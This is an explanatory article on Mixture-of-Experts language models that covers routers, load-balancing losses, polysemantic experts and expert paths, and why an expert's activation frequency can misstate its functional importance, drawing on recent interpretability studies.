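# Polysemantic experts in Mixture-of-Experts language models, and why activation frequency can misidentify the experts that matter

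## What are experts, routers and ablations?

A Mixture-of-Experts language model is a neural network that predicts text, using only a small part of the network for each piece of text. Most large language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process text as tokens (words or fragments of words). Each layer of an ordinary, or "dense", transformer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A Mixture-of-Experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many, called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few of them for each token. This lets developers add parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, with little extra computation per token. It is now the usual design for large models. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) found it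 in all ten of the top-ranked models with published architectures on the comparison site Artificial Analysis.

Developers choose the number and size of the experts but, despite the name, don't assign them specialties such as biology or law. Any division of labour emerges during training, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each expert does. A common first step is to count how often the router selects each expert, since its selections are easy to record. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), for instance, defines the "language-related experts" of a layer as those that the router selects most often for tokens of a given language. Judging whether such counts identify the experts that matter requires some detail about what happens inside a layer.

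### One token through one layer

A token arrives at a layer as a vector x, a list of numbers (4,096 in the model Mixtral). This vector is the token's current state in the residual stream, a running total that passes through the whole model. The attention step adds an update to the total, and then the feed-forward part adds another. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) stress in *The Expert Strikes Back* that the final state is therefore a sum of contributions from all the earlier components, and that a component can influence the prediction only through what it adds.

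In a Mixture-of-Experts layer the second update takes four steps.

1. The router computes one score per expert. It holds a learned vector for each expert and multiplies it with x, so the router is a linear map and nothing more elaborate.
2. The k experts with the highest scores go forward and the rest do no work on this token. This is top-k routing.
3. A softmax function turns scores into positive routing weights.
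4. Each selected expert processes x. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its routing weight, adds up the results and passes the sum to the residual stream.

In symbols, with Eᵢ(x) for the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) for its routing weight, the layer's update is

y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x),

where gᵢ(x) is zero for every expert that the router did not select.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and k is 2, so the router selects the first two. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024) applies the softmax to the selected scores only, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini et al., 2024) applies it to all four scores and then keeps the top two weights, 0.61 and 0.22, without rescaling them to sum to 1. Both methods select the same experts, but OLMoE's smaller weights make the layer's update smaller.

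An expert's contribution is therefore the product of its router weight and its output, gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x). Selection guarantees only that the weight is above zero, and that weight may be small. Herbst and colleagues point out that a selected expert can also return a vector close to zero, in which case it contributes almost nothing.

### The models that recur

Three models without shared experts appear often in this research. Mixtral-8x7B, from Mistral AI, has 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them per token. OLMoE-1B-7B, built by Muennighoff and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere, has 6.9 billion parameters and uses 1.3 billion per token. The third is Qwen3-30B-A3B, from Alibaba, whose Qwen Team describes its layout in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) lists it as having 30.5 billion parameters and using 3.3 billion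 per token. The table adds three models with shared experts. Its "even share" column gives k divided by the number of experts, the fraction of tokens each expert would process if the router used all of them equally.

| Model | Mixture-of-Experts layers | Experts per layer | Selected per token (k) | Even share | Shared experts per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 25% | none |
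| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | none |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 6.25% | none |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 24 | 60 | 4 | 6.7% | 1 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 27 | 64 | 6 | 9.4% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 26 | 64 | 6 | 9.4% | 2 |

An expert is identified by its layer and its position in that layer, so Mixtral has 256 experts in total and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144. Newer models tend to have more, smaller experts. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 256 per layer, of which the router selects eight, plus one shared expert (*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, 2026). Having more, smaller experts allows more combinations. Choosing two experts out of eight gives 28 possible selections per layer, while choosing eight out of 64 gives about 4.4 billion.

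### Shared experts

A shared expert processes every token, regardless of the router's scores. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) adopted shared experts in *DeepSeekMoE* to reduce duplication. Many tokens require the same general knowledge, and without a shared expert to store it, several experts may each learn a copy.

They also disabled the shared expert in a trained model with two billion parameters and let the router select one more ordinary expert, to keep the amount of computation the same. The model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token, where lower is better) rose from 1.808 to 2.414 on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. That is worse than the 2.060 of their dense comparison model, which had a tenth of the parameters.

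The damage caused by removing a shared expert does not show that shared experts are a better design. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models from scratch with and without a shared expert and found the version with one slightly worse, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) records no measurable gain in quality. A trained model can perform much worse after losing a component it has learned to rely on, even if a model trained without that component would have performed well. Removal experiments on trained models therefore cannot show whether a component was needed in the first place.

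The activation frequency of shared experts is uninformative because it is 100% by design, so researchers normally leave them out of rankings.

### Load balancing, and why use stays unequal

Left alone, a router tends to settle on a few favourites. The experts it selects early get more training, improve, and so attract more tokens. In a run that Muennighoff and colleagues trained without any countermeasure, the first layer's router initially sent all tokens to a single expert and later added a second, while the others stayed mostly idle as "dead weights". The usual remedy is an extra penalty during training, the load-balancing loss:

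L = N · Σᵢ fᵢ · Pᵢ.

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens in a training batch that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives that expert. The sum is large when the experts with the most tokens also have the highest probabilities, so reducing it spreads the tokens more evenly. OLMoE adds the penalty to its total loss with a weight of 0.01. The model DeepSeek-V3 popularised a newer scheme that drops the penalty and instead adjusts a bias on each expert's score.

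The term fᵢ is the expert's activation frequency within the batch, so training pushes this frequency towards the even share, whatever the expert does. An expert may have an unremarkable frequency because of this pressure.

Experts are still used unevenly, partly because the penalty is weak compared with the prediction loss and partly because it acts on averages. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the choice of text to average over matters a lot. Common training software computed the penalty over a handful of sequences at a time, often all from one domain, which pushed the router to spread even a single stretch of computer code across all the experts. The paper instead computed it over a large mixed batch. With the small batches, no expert's activation frequency on code or mathematics exceeded 0.15, while with the mixed batch many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics.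 Qwen3 uses the mixed-batch version. Expert use also varies with the kind of text in OLMoE, where the experts share general web text almost evenly but one expert in the first layer processes nearly every token of scientific papers.

Whether a model's load looks balanced also depends on the measure. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) calls the load in a 35-billion-parameter model well balanced because the typical layer has no unused experts. In the same measurements, the busier half of the experts receives 88.8% of the routing on Wikipedia text and 81.3% on code, compared with 50% under perfect balance. The busiest experts also differ between the two kinds of text. The top 64 per layer overlap by 16%, less than the 25% expected by chance.

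Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026), in *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, counted "effective experts", the number of equally used experts that would give the same spread as the actual, unequal use. On ordinary prompts, the effective number was 90% of the available experts in Mixtral, 64% in OLMoE and 35% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They calculated these figures separately for each prompt, and a short prompt has few tokens to spread over Qwen3's 128 experts, so part of the concentration in Qwen3 probably reflects prompt length. Activation frequency always depends on the text as well as the expert, so the same expert can be used often in one body of text and not at all in another.

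### Polysemantic neurons, experts and paths

A component is polysemantic when it responds or contributes to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers first used the word for neurons. An expert converts x into an intermediate list of numbers, then computes its output from that list. Each entry in the list is a neuron. An OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons and a Mixtral expert has 14,336. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens.

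The leading explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks that had to store five concepts, or "features", in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

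This arrangement makes features interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully on, its neighbours appear to be about 31% on (the cosine of 72 degrees). The two features further away get negative values, which the network's last step sets to zero. Most features are off most of the time, so interference is rare and the arrangement is still worthwhile.

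Superposition and polysemantic neurons often occur together, but Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) note in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two features in two dimensions can be at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to both neurons. The features then do not interfere, but each neuron responds to both.

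An expert can also be polysemantic, even if each of its neurons has a single function, because a thousand single-purpose neurons may serve many purposes between them. Dai and colleagues gave a reason to expect this in layers with few experts, such as eight or sixteen. The tokens that reach any one expert will cover very different kinds of knowledge, and the expert has to store it all, which they call "knowledge hybridity". Researchers disagree about how far this holds in models with many small experts. Ye and colleagues describe experts as polysemantic, while Herbst and colleagues describe them as specialists in narrow tasks.

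The largest unit is the expert path, the sequence of experts that a token passes through from layer to layer. Researchers often simplify it to the top-scoring expert in each layer. Paths can be far more specific than experts simply because there are so many more of them. Nine layers of 32 experts contain 288 experts but about 35 trillion possible paths. An expert that processes both commas and chemical formulas may therefore lie on a different path for each, and a path with one clear meaning can consist entirely of polysemantic experts.

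### Use and importance

Activation frequency is the share of tokens in a given body of text for which the router selects an expert. Researchers can measure it in one pass over the text without changing the model. In an ablation, they remove or block a component, for instance by setting an expert's output to zero, and observe what changes. An expert's functional importance is how much ablating it changes a stated measure, such as prediction loss or the share of harmful requests that the model declines.

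An expert's activation frequency is how often the router selects it, while its importance is how much the model's behaviour changes when it is removed. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) describes a standard procedure for shrinking models that uses statistics such as frequency to estimate importance: it ranks the experts by the statistic, deletes the lowest, and briefly retrains the model to recover lost ability. This estimate may be wrong in either direction. A frequently selected expert may add little at each token or duplicate what other experts add, and a rarely selected expert may supply something that no other component can.

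The gap is harder to see when an expert has two functions. Suppose an expert in a layer like OLMoE's, where the even share is 12.5%, processes commas, which make up 12% of the text, and units of medical dosage, which make up 0.5%. Its frequency is exactly average, and anyone who reads through its tokens will label it a comma expert. If other experts handle commas equally well but nothing else in the model handles dosages, ablating it doesn't affect the loss on commas but raises the loss on dosage units by, say, 2 nats, cutting the probability of the right token to about a seventh of what it was. The average rise over the whole text is only 0.005 × 2, or 0.01 nats, which looks negligible. The expert is used almost entirely for commas, where it is dispensable, and even ablation misses its role in dosages unless the researcher tests on text about medicines.

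The opposite confusion is also possible, because ablating an expert removes all its functions together. If an expert helps the model both refuse harmful requests and form sentences, refusals could fall after its removal because of either loss, since a model that can no longer form sentences does not write recognisable refusals. To tell which loss is responsible, researchers also need to measure the ablated model's grammar or general fluency.

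## Do single experts have one function or several?

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 often writes "Wait" when it rechecks its work. In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) recorded the model's routing during a simulated laboratory task, in which it had to tune the frequency of crystals to start a reactor. In the layer they examined, the experts that the router most often chose for "Wait" were also the ones it chose for "microscope", "frequency" and "crystal". Those words have little to do with rechecking work, so these experts appear to have several unrelated functions.

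The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a text about tuning crystals repeats those words constantly and they would rank high for almost any expert. Olson and colleagues also offered a different reading, concluding that experts specialise by pattern of thought. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that redescribes each hidden state (the vector x that represents a token at a given layer) as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. One feature was active on "Wait" and also on "bet", "probably" and "attempt", and the router sent these words to much the same experts. Yet one of the five experts most often chosen for "Wait" is also among the top five for "UUID" (a type of computer identifier) and for the number "559". Grouping tokens by feature reveals a regularity in the routing, but the same experts also process unrelated tokens.

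The paper's main experiments are more controlled. In 1,000 pairs of sentences, the same word appeared either in one sense or in two, as when people "carry" camping gear and sound "carries" over water. The researchers counted the experts that both uses had in common, o, and corrected for chance:

overlap = (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N).

DeepSeek-R1 selects k = 8 of N = 256 experts, so two random selections share 0.25 experts on average, and four shared experts give an overlap of 0.48 on a scale where 1 means identical selections. In all six models, overlap was higher when the sense was the same. The difference was largest in the middle layers, but averaged over all layers it was only a few hundredths. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives a stronger example, in which "bank" shared only 14% of its experts between a river and a finance context at two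 of three routing steps, but this is a single pair of phrases. Meaning does affect routing, but a router can still send several unrelated meanings to one expert.

### What the router can detect

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hidden state has 2,048 entries and the router has 128 vectors, one per expert. The router therefore measures the state along at most 128 independent directions, and the remaining 1,920 or more cannot affect which experts it selects. In gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer, the router measures at most 32 directions out of 2,880.

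Ye and colleagues use this fact to split each hidden state exactly into two parts at right angles to each other:

x = x_visible + x_blind.

The router-visible part of x is its projection onto the span of the router's vectors, and the router-blind part is the remainder. If R is the matrix of the router's vectors, then R · x_blind = 0, so the scores depend only on x_visible. This holds for any linear router.

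One expert can perform different functions on tokens that receive the same router scores. For example, if states have three entries and two experts have router vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the states (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −5) both produce scores of 2 and 1. The third entry is router-blind, so both tokens go to the same expert. But that expert receives the whole state, including the third entry, and can respond to the two tokens in opposite ways.

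Each choice of an expert is also coarse. The average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B processes one token in sixteen, and few narrow functions apply to that much ordinary text. An expert with an average load must therefore handle either something very common or several rarer things. The layer's full choice is much finer, since there are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose eight experts out of 128. Ye and colleagues analysed only the top-scoring expert at each layer, which makes a layer's routing look coarser than it is.

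To find out what each part contains, Ye and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict some property from a vector, on about two million tokens in six models. Probes on the router-visible part predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time, which only confirms that the split works, because this part contains everything the router uses. For the next layer's top expert, probes on the visible part were right about 35% of the time and probes on the blind part 65–75%. The researchers infer that experts in one layer transform the blind content and that the next router, which measures different directions, detects the result.

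The probes alone don't establish this inference, though it is plausible. The blind part also predicted the *current* layer's expert about 67% of the time, although it cannot influence that choice, so good prediction may reflect only correlation. The blind part also has many more dimensions for a probe to use. An accuracy of 35% is well above the 1–3% expected from uniform random guessing among 32 to 128 experts, so it is more than the "almost no information" the paper describes.

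Routing depends largely on a few large entries in the hidden state. In OLMoE, 40 of the 2,048 entries, chosen for their typical size, were enough to predict the top expert in about half of cases, while 40 random entries managed about 3%. Router weights also tend to be largest on the entries that are already largest (a correlation of about 0.6 across models). Language, token identity and position in the text showed up mainly in the part of the hidden state the router is blind to, especially in the middle layers. If routing in those layers largely ignores which word a token is, an expert's most common words will be a poor guide to why the router chose it.

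### Similar states, similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, reach a related conclusion from geometry. For two hidden states x₁ and x₂,

‖R x₁ − R x₂‖ ≤ ‖R‖ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖,

where ‖R‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch any vector. Nearly identical states must receive nearly identical scores, and so usually the same experts. There is no such limit in the other direction. The states (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −5) are ten units apart and have identical scores.

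Wang and colleagues proved a tighter version, which mainly counts the directions along which real hidden states vary, and checked it on the middle layers of five models. When they plotted the distance between pairs of tokens against the distance between their scores, the points formed a triangle, because close pairs had close scores but distant pairs had close scores only some of the time. In their abstract, they call similar states "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use, but the plot supports only "sufficient", since very different tokens sometimes share experts.

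The load-balancing loss adds to this mixing. Suppose that every hidden state in a batch is a shared vector μ plus an individual part ξ, and that the individual parts average out to zero. Each expert's average score is then its entry in Rμ. If μ gives one expert a higher score than the others, that expert receives more than its share of tokens across the batch, which the loss penalises. The penalty disappears when Rμ has the same value for every expert, because adding the same number to every score changes neither their order nor the softmax weights. Balancing therefore pushes the router to ignore whatever the tokens in a batch have in common, such as the subject of medicine in a batch of medical text. Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains the loss of specialisation that Qiu and colleagues found with small batches.

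The proof assumes small scores and a simplified loss, and it leaves out the model's main goal of predicting text, so real routers should show the effect only in part. In gpt-oss-20b, hidden states become more alike in the deeper layers while the router's scores do not, and the router gives little weight to the direction that the states share. Two models trained without a balancing loss did not suppress the shared direction. However, in one of them, Trinity-Mini, the hidden states did not become more alike with depth, and its developers used a different training algorithm, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. Suppression also does not make routers use experts evenly in practice. *The Illusion of Specialization* describes a "standing committee" of experts that receives most of the routing in every subject.

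If expert use follows hidden states, an expert's apparent function will depend on everything that shapes those states. Wang and colleagues placed the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a programming context. The two uses shared most of their experts in the first layer of gpt-oss-20b and fewer in later layers. They also compared written solutions to 30 mathematics competition problems. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same as one model's solutions to different problems, so a model's way of writing affected routing about as much as the mathematics did.

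Which experts a model uses also depends on whether it is reading a prompt or writing an answer. In its deeper layers, gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts to read a hard exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon, but its routing for the two diverged once it began to answer. Keeping only the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the loss by less than 10% on prompts but by much more on answers. Someone who had recorded only prompts would have missed what the other 20 experts do.

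### Counting the topics of one expert

These arguments explain how an expert could come to have many functions. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tried to count them in *RouterInterp*. For each expert in a layer, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predict whether the router will select it. A language model described each feature, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single domain should have all 20 features in one cluster, while features scattered at random would fall into about 16.6 clusters. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.

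Experts are thus more coherent than a random collection but much less coherent than a specialist in one field. The contrast matters more than the exact number, because a subject such as medicine might span several of the 50 clusters. The method also assigned each feature to at most one expert, so the experts' lists can't overlap, which may have made them more varied.

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons for such mixtures. The first is the load-balancing pressure just described. The second is based on superposition. Features that rarely occur together seldom interfere, so a layer may do better to combine unrelated functions in one expert than related ones. For example, an expert that handles both tax law and birdsong would seldom have to process both at once.

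### Following a token from layer to layer

A sequence of expert choices can be precise even if each choice is coarse, provided successive routers measure different directions. To illustrate this, Ye and colleagues collected 500 colons from generated text and traced the top-scoring expert for each through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some introduced a type in computer code (as in "a: int"), some introduced a list, and some separated hours from minutes. Each use followed a visibly different set of paths, although the token was the same.

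The picture is striking, but it has no accompanying measure of how far the bundles differ. The three uses also came from different kinds of text, such as code, notices and server logs. Attention mixes information from the surrounding text into the colon's hidden state, so the paths may partly reflect whether the colon appears in code or prose rather than what function it serves. Comparing colons with different functions in the same document would be a stricter test.

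In a larger analysis of about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text, Ye and colleagues grouped tokens whose top-scoring experts in gpt-oss-20b matched exactly through nine middle layers. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words of similar meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese for blood lipids and the Spanish for fat. There are so many possible sequences of experts, or paths, that matches like these are unlikely to be accidental. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) likewise found that tokens concentrate on a small fraction of the possible paths, even under ordinary routing. In *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, Antoine, Bechet and Langlais (2025) could predict a word's part of speech from its path.

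To see where this structure comes from, Ye and colleagues sorted hidden states into 32 clusters at each of the nine layers and grouped the tokens that stayed together throughout. They did this separately for the visible part, the blind part and the whole state, and then drew ten tokens from each of 100 groups. An automatic rater found at least 95% of the groups interpretable in all three versions. The difference lay in what the groups contained:

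| Part of the hidden state used for grouping | Distinct tokens among ten examples |
|---|---|
| Router-visible | 4.3 |
| Router-blind | 1.1 |
| Whole state | 1.4 |

Groups based on the blind part were trivially coherent because they mostly repeated one token. Groups based on the visible part contained different words with similar roles, so the directions that the router measures carry something more abstract than word identity. This doesn't quite prove the claim in the paper's title, *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, because the comparison is between parts of the hidden state, not between paths and single experts. The paper relies mainly on earlier work for the claim that single experts are polysemantic. Paths are more specific than single experts simply because there are more of them, so their specificity doesn't show that single experts have several functions.

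### The case for specialised neurons

Herbst and colleagues take the opposite view, that an expert is a sensible unit to interpret by itself. They begin by arguing that a single neuron can reliably indicate whether a concept is present if the network devotes that neuron to the concept, but not if it spreads the concept over many polysemantic neurons.

They tested this with k-sparse probing, where k is the number of neurons, not experts. For a concept such as "this token is a verb", the method finds the k neurons whose average activity differs most between verbs and other tokens, then trains a simple classifier on those neurons alone. The classifier's score is F1, which combines precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds), and has a maximum of 1. The study covered 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics),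 code and general text, in six Mixture-of-Experts and six dense models.

With a single neuron, the Mixture-of-Experts models often came close to their best scores, while the dense models did much worse and needed more neurons to reach similar scores. OLMoE scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with several times as many active parameters. Models that select a smaller fraction of their experts, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, also scored higher than Mixtral, which selects a quarter.

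The design favours this outcome. For each concept, the researchers probed every layer of a dense model and every expert of a Mixture-of-Experts model, then reported the best result from each. OLMo-7B has 32 layers and OLMoE has 1,024 experts, so OLMoE's best result would tend to be better even if its typical expert were no cleaner than a typical dense layer. The same problem affects the trend across models, because Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts and Mixtral only 256.

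The tokens also differed, because each dense layer classified all 5,000 examples of a concept, half of them positive, while an expert classified only those that the router sent to it. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter. This filtering can change the balance of positive and negative examples. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are verbs, a classifier that labels every token a verb has an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on a balanced set.

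These objections don't overturn the finding that, for most of the 58 concepts, Mixture-of-Experts models contain a neuron that tracks the concept. But that finding concerns only the best expert for each concept, and doesn't show what else that expert does or what a typical expert is like.

### Why sparse routing might reduce interference

The toy models of Chaudhari and colleagues suggest why routing could produce cleaner neurons. Like the networks of Elhage and colleagues that they build on, these models must reconstruct many features from a few hidden dimensions. In one comparison, each network had 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions in total. The dense network kept all 20 dimensions together, while the others divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. With more experts, each dimension had to hold fewer features. Features that go to different experts never occupy the same hidden vector,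 so they cannot interfere. Superposition was still useful to the dense network, which had the lowest error at every level of feature sparsity, although its lead shrank as the number of experts grew.

In 100 models with ten experts each and ordinary starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no features free of interference, 387 had one and 152 had two or more. When all features were equally important, experts put all of them in superposition. Nobody knows how the importance of features is distributed in real language, and Chaudhari and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to large models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) offers some support, reporting that a small trained MoE with five layers learned fewer but more specific features than a comparable dense model.

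The toy results also need careful interpretation because "monosemantic" in that paper means free of interference, and an expert without interference can still have many functions. The paper describes a theoretical model with no superposition, which has a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together. With 100 features, ten of them active at a time, this model would need about 17 trillion experts, and each would still represent ten features.

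### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then labeled whole experts automatically. They passed two million tokens through each model in 32-token snippets. For each expert, they ranked the snippets by the norm of the expert's largest contribution to the residual stream, gᵢ(x) · ‖Eᵢ(x)‖. They gave a language model 20 of the top 40 snippets and the tokens that the expert's output most promoted, and it wrote a one-sentence label. In a second run, the same model used the label to separate ten other top snippets from ten that belonged to other experts. Across 14 layers of three models, most labels had an F1 score above 0.8.

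That is a good result for the snippets tested, but they are a tiny part of each expert's work. Two million tokens make 62,500 snippets, of which the top 40 are fewer than one in a thousand. An OLMoE expert with an even share of the load processes about 250,000 of the tokens. Because the test snippets also came from the top 40, a high score shows only that the label fits the expert's strongest contributions. *RouterInterp*'s descriptions, which had to predict whether the router would select an expert, scored 0.60 on OLMoE. The procedures differ too much for a direct comparison, but one would expect lower scores if the router selects an expert for more functions than appear in its strongest contributions.

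One failed label described an OLMoE expert as "predict the second half of common abbreviations", because "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 snippets. The expert also completed "An" as "Answers" and "j" as "jungle", and it continued file paths and web addresses. The label had perfect precision but covered only 30% of the true cases. A more successful label, which scored 0.88, described an expert as handling names from Asian and African cultures. On closer inspection, Herbst and colleagues found that this expert responds to recurring letter sequences inside names, and one of its snippets came from GuruFocus, a finance website.

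They also compared the tokens that experts receive with the tokens they promote, across a million tokens of text. They grouped the vocabulary into clusters and measured how far each expert differs from its layer's average, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The table gives their results for three OLMoE experts, using 5,000 clusters.

| Expert's apparent task | What the router sends it | What its output promotes | Input score | Output score |
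|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets in LaTeX | All kinds of tokens | Closing brackets and similar symbols | 0.065 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing-game terms | Mostly common connecting words | Game terms such as "spell" and "raid" | 0.102 | 0.417 |
| Fragments of names | Pieces of foreign and transliterated names | Varied word fragments | 0.176 | 0.130 |

The role-playing expert is the clearest example of how routing can hide an expert's function. Its most frequent tokens include "and", "of" and "into", which suggest a grammar expert, but its output favours the vocabulary of games. Its score of 0.417 is still well short of exclusive specialisation. An expert that devoted 60% of its output to clusters no other expert used, and otherwise matched the layer's average, would score about 0.40.

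### The trigger-and-target test

A label may describe when an expert is active but not how it affects the model. Herbst and colleagues therefore chose 30 OLMoE experts at random from three layers and had a language model use each expert's label to write 20 test sentences. Every sentence had a trigger, where the expert should be active, and a target, which the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". They measured the expert's effect by direct logit attribution, which projects its contribution onto the model's output vocabulary to calculate how much it raises the target's score.

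In most cases the expert ranked first or among the top eight of the layer's 64 experts. A top-eight rank is easy to reach, however, because OLMoE selects only eight experts per token, so any selected expert that raises the target's score at all is in the top eight. The control condition is also limited evidence. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the tested expert out 80% of the time, but with eight selections out of 64 it would leave out an average expert 87.5% of the time. The difference between the conditions does support the labels, since the router consistently selected the same experts on their own sentences.

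Attribution also differs from ablation in that it captures only an expert's direct effect on the final prediction. An expert in an early layer may matter mainly because later layers build on its output, as in the hand-off that Ye and colleagues propose, and attribution misses that. It can also credit an expert whose removal the rest of the model would compensate for. Herbst and colleagues themselves recommend checking labels by ablation and treating them as tentative until then.

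### How far the two positions conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the papers measure different things. Ye and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues look at everything the router sends to an expert, or at the features that predict the router's choice. Herbst and colleagues look at the neurons inside an expert and at its strongest contributions. The role-playing expert fits both accounts. It receives connecting words from all sorts of text, but it also receives the router-blind part of each hidden state, so it can respond strongly to an "and" in a list of game characters and weakly to an "and" elsewhere. Herbst and colleagues claim only that experts are specialised enough for a short label to be useful, not that they are entirely monosemantic.

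Some of the conflict is real. Part of the argument for treating experts as units is that the router sends each one a "coherent family of inputs". The LaTeX expert in the same paper is a counterexample because it receives all kinds of tokens, and the roughly 11 clusters per expert in *RouterInterp* suggest that such experts are not unusual.

The other open issue is whether an expert's weaker contributions matter. An expert might add a vector of length 4 at each of its 40 peak tokens and one of length 0.5 at 250,000 others. A label based on the peaks would then cover contributions with a total length of 160 and leave out a total of 125,000. The small vectors might be noise that has little effect on the rest of the model, or they might be a second function spread thinly over a lot of text. Neither activation frequency nor the label can distinguish these cases. A direct test would be to ablate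 the expert only on the tokens that its label does not cover and measure the change in loss there.

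## Which experts handle syntax, and why are they used so often?

The common words that OLMoE's role-playing expert receives, such as "and" and "of", are function words. These include articles, prepositions, pronouns, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs, and they connect the content words (mainly nouns, adjectives and ordinary verbs) that carry a text's subject. Chung and Pennebaker (2007), in *The Psychological Functions of Function Words*, report that a typical native English speaker knows over 100,000 words. Fewer than 400 are function words, but these account for more than half of daily speech.

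### Common words in every kind of text

The share of function words changes little with the topic. In Chung and Pennebaker's 67-million-word archive of novels, newspapers, diaries, blogs and conversations, the 20 most common words were all function words. They made up 30% of the text on average, from 23% in internet writing to 34% in essays about emotional events. In *When Small Words Foretell Academic Success*, Pennebaker, Chung and colleagues (2014) found that about 370 function words made up 57% of the words in more than 50,000 college admissions essays, with a standard deviation of only 3.6 percentage points.

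The share is lower when counting tokens, because punctuation marks are tokens too and long words, most of which are content words, are split into several tokens each. In Antoine and colleagues' English sample, 38% of tokens were punctuation, determiners (such as "the" and "this"), prepositions, pronouns, conjunctions or particles. Including auxiliary verbs would raise the figure, but the study counted them as verbs.

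Experts that handle grammar have an advantage in any ranking by activation frequency, because grammatical tokens are common in every kind of text. Suppose a layer is like OLMoE's, where each expert would process 12.5% of tokens if the load were spread evenly. One expert processes two-thirds of all determiners, prepositions and punctuation marks, which together make up 30% of tokens, so its activation frequency is about 20% on news reports, contracts and recipes alike. Another expert processes every legal term, and its frequency is 15% on contracts, 1% on news and zero on recipes. The grammar expert ranks high on all three kinds of text and the legal expert only on contracts, regardless of how much each contributes to the model's predictions.

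Training partly counteracts this advantage. When developers compute the load-balancing loss over a large mixed batch, the legal expert's light use on recipes can offset its heavy use on contracts. But the grammar expert gets more than its share of tokens in every batch, so the loss pushes the router to divide function words among several experts. The frequency of some function words also depends on genre. "I" makes up 1% of the published texts in Chung and Pennebaker's archive and almost 6% of the emotional essays, so an expert for first-person pronouns would activate often or rarely depending on the text.

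An expert that is used equally often on every topic does not necessarily handle syntax. Lasy and colleagues broke the Pile down by source and found that each expert's tokens came from those sources in close to the same proportions as the whole corpus. Function words could produce this pattern, but so could load balancing over small batches.

### Routing by part of speech

Reports of syntactic routing go back several years. *ST-MoE* (2022) described experts for punctuation, verbs, and conjunctions and articles. These were selected examples; many other experts had no clear specialty, and the paper found no specialized experts in the half of the model that writes the output. *OpenMoE* (2024) found that "have", "has" and "had" went mostly to one expert regardless of context. Jiang and colleagues saw almost no routing by topic in Mixtral, but found that the indentation in computer code always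 went to the same experts.

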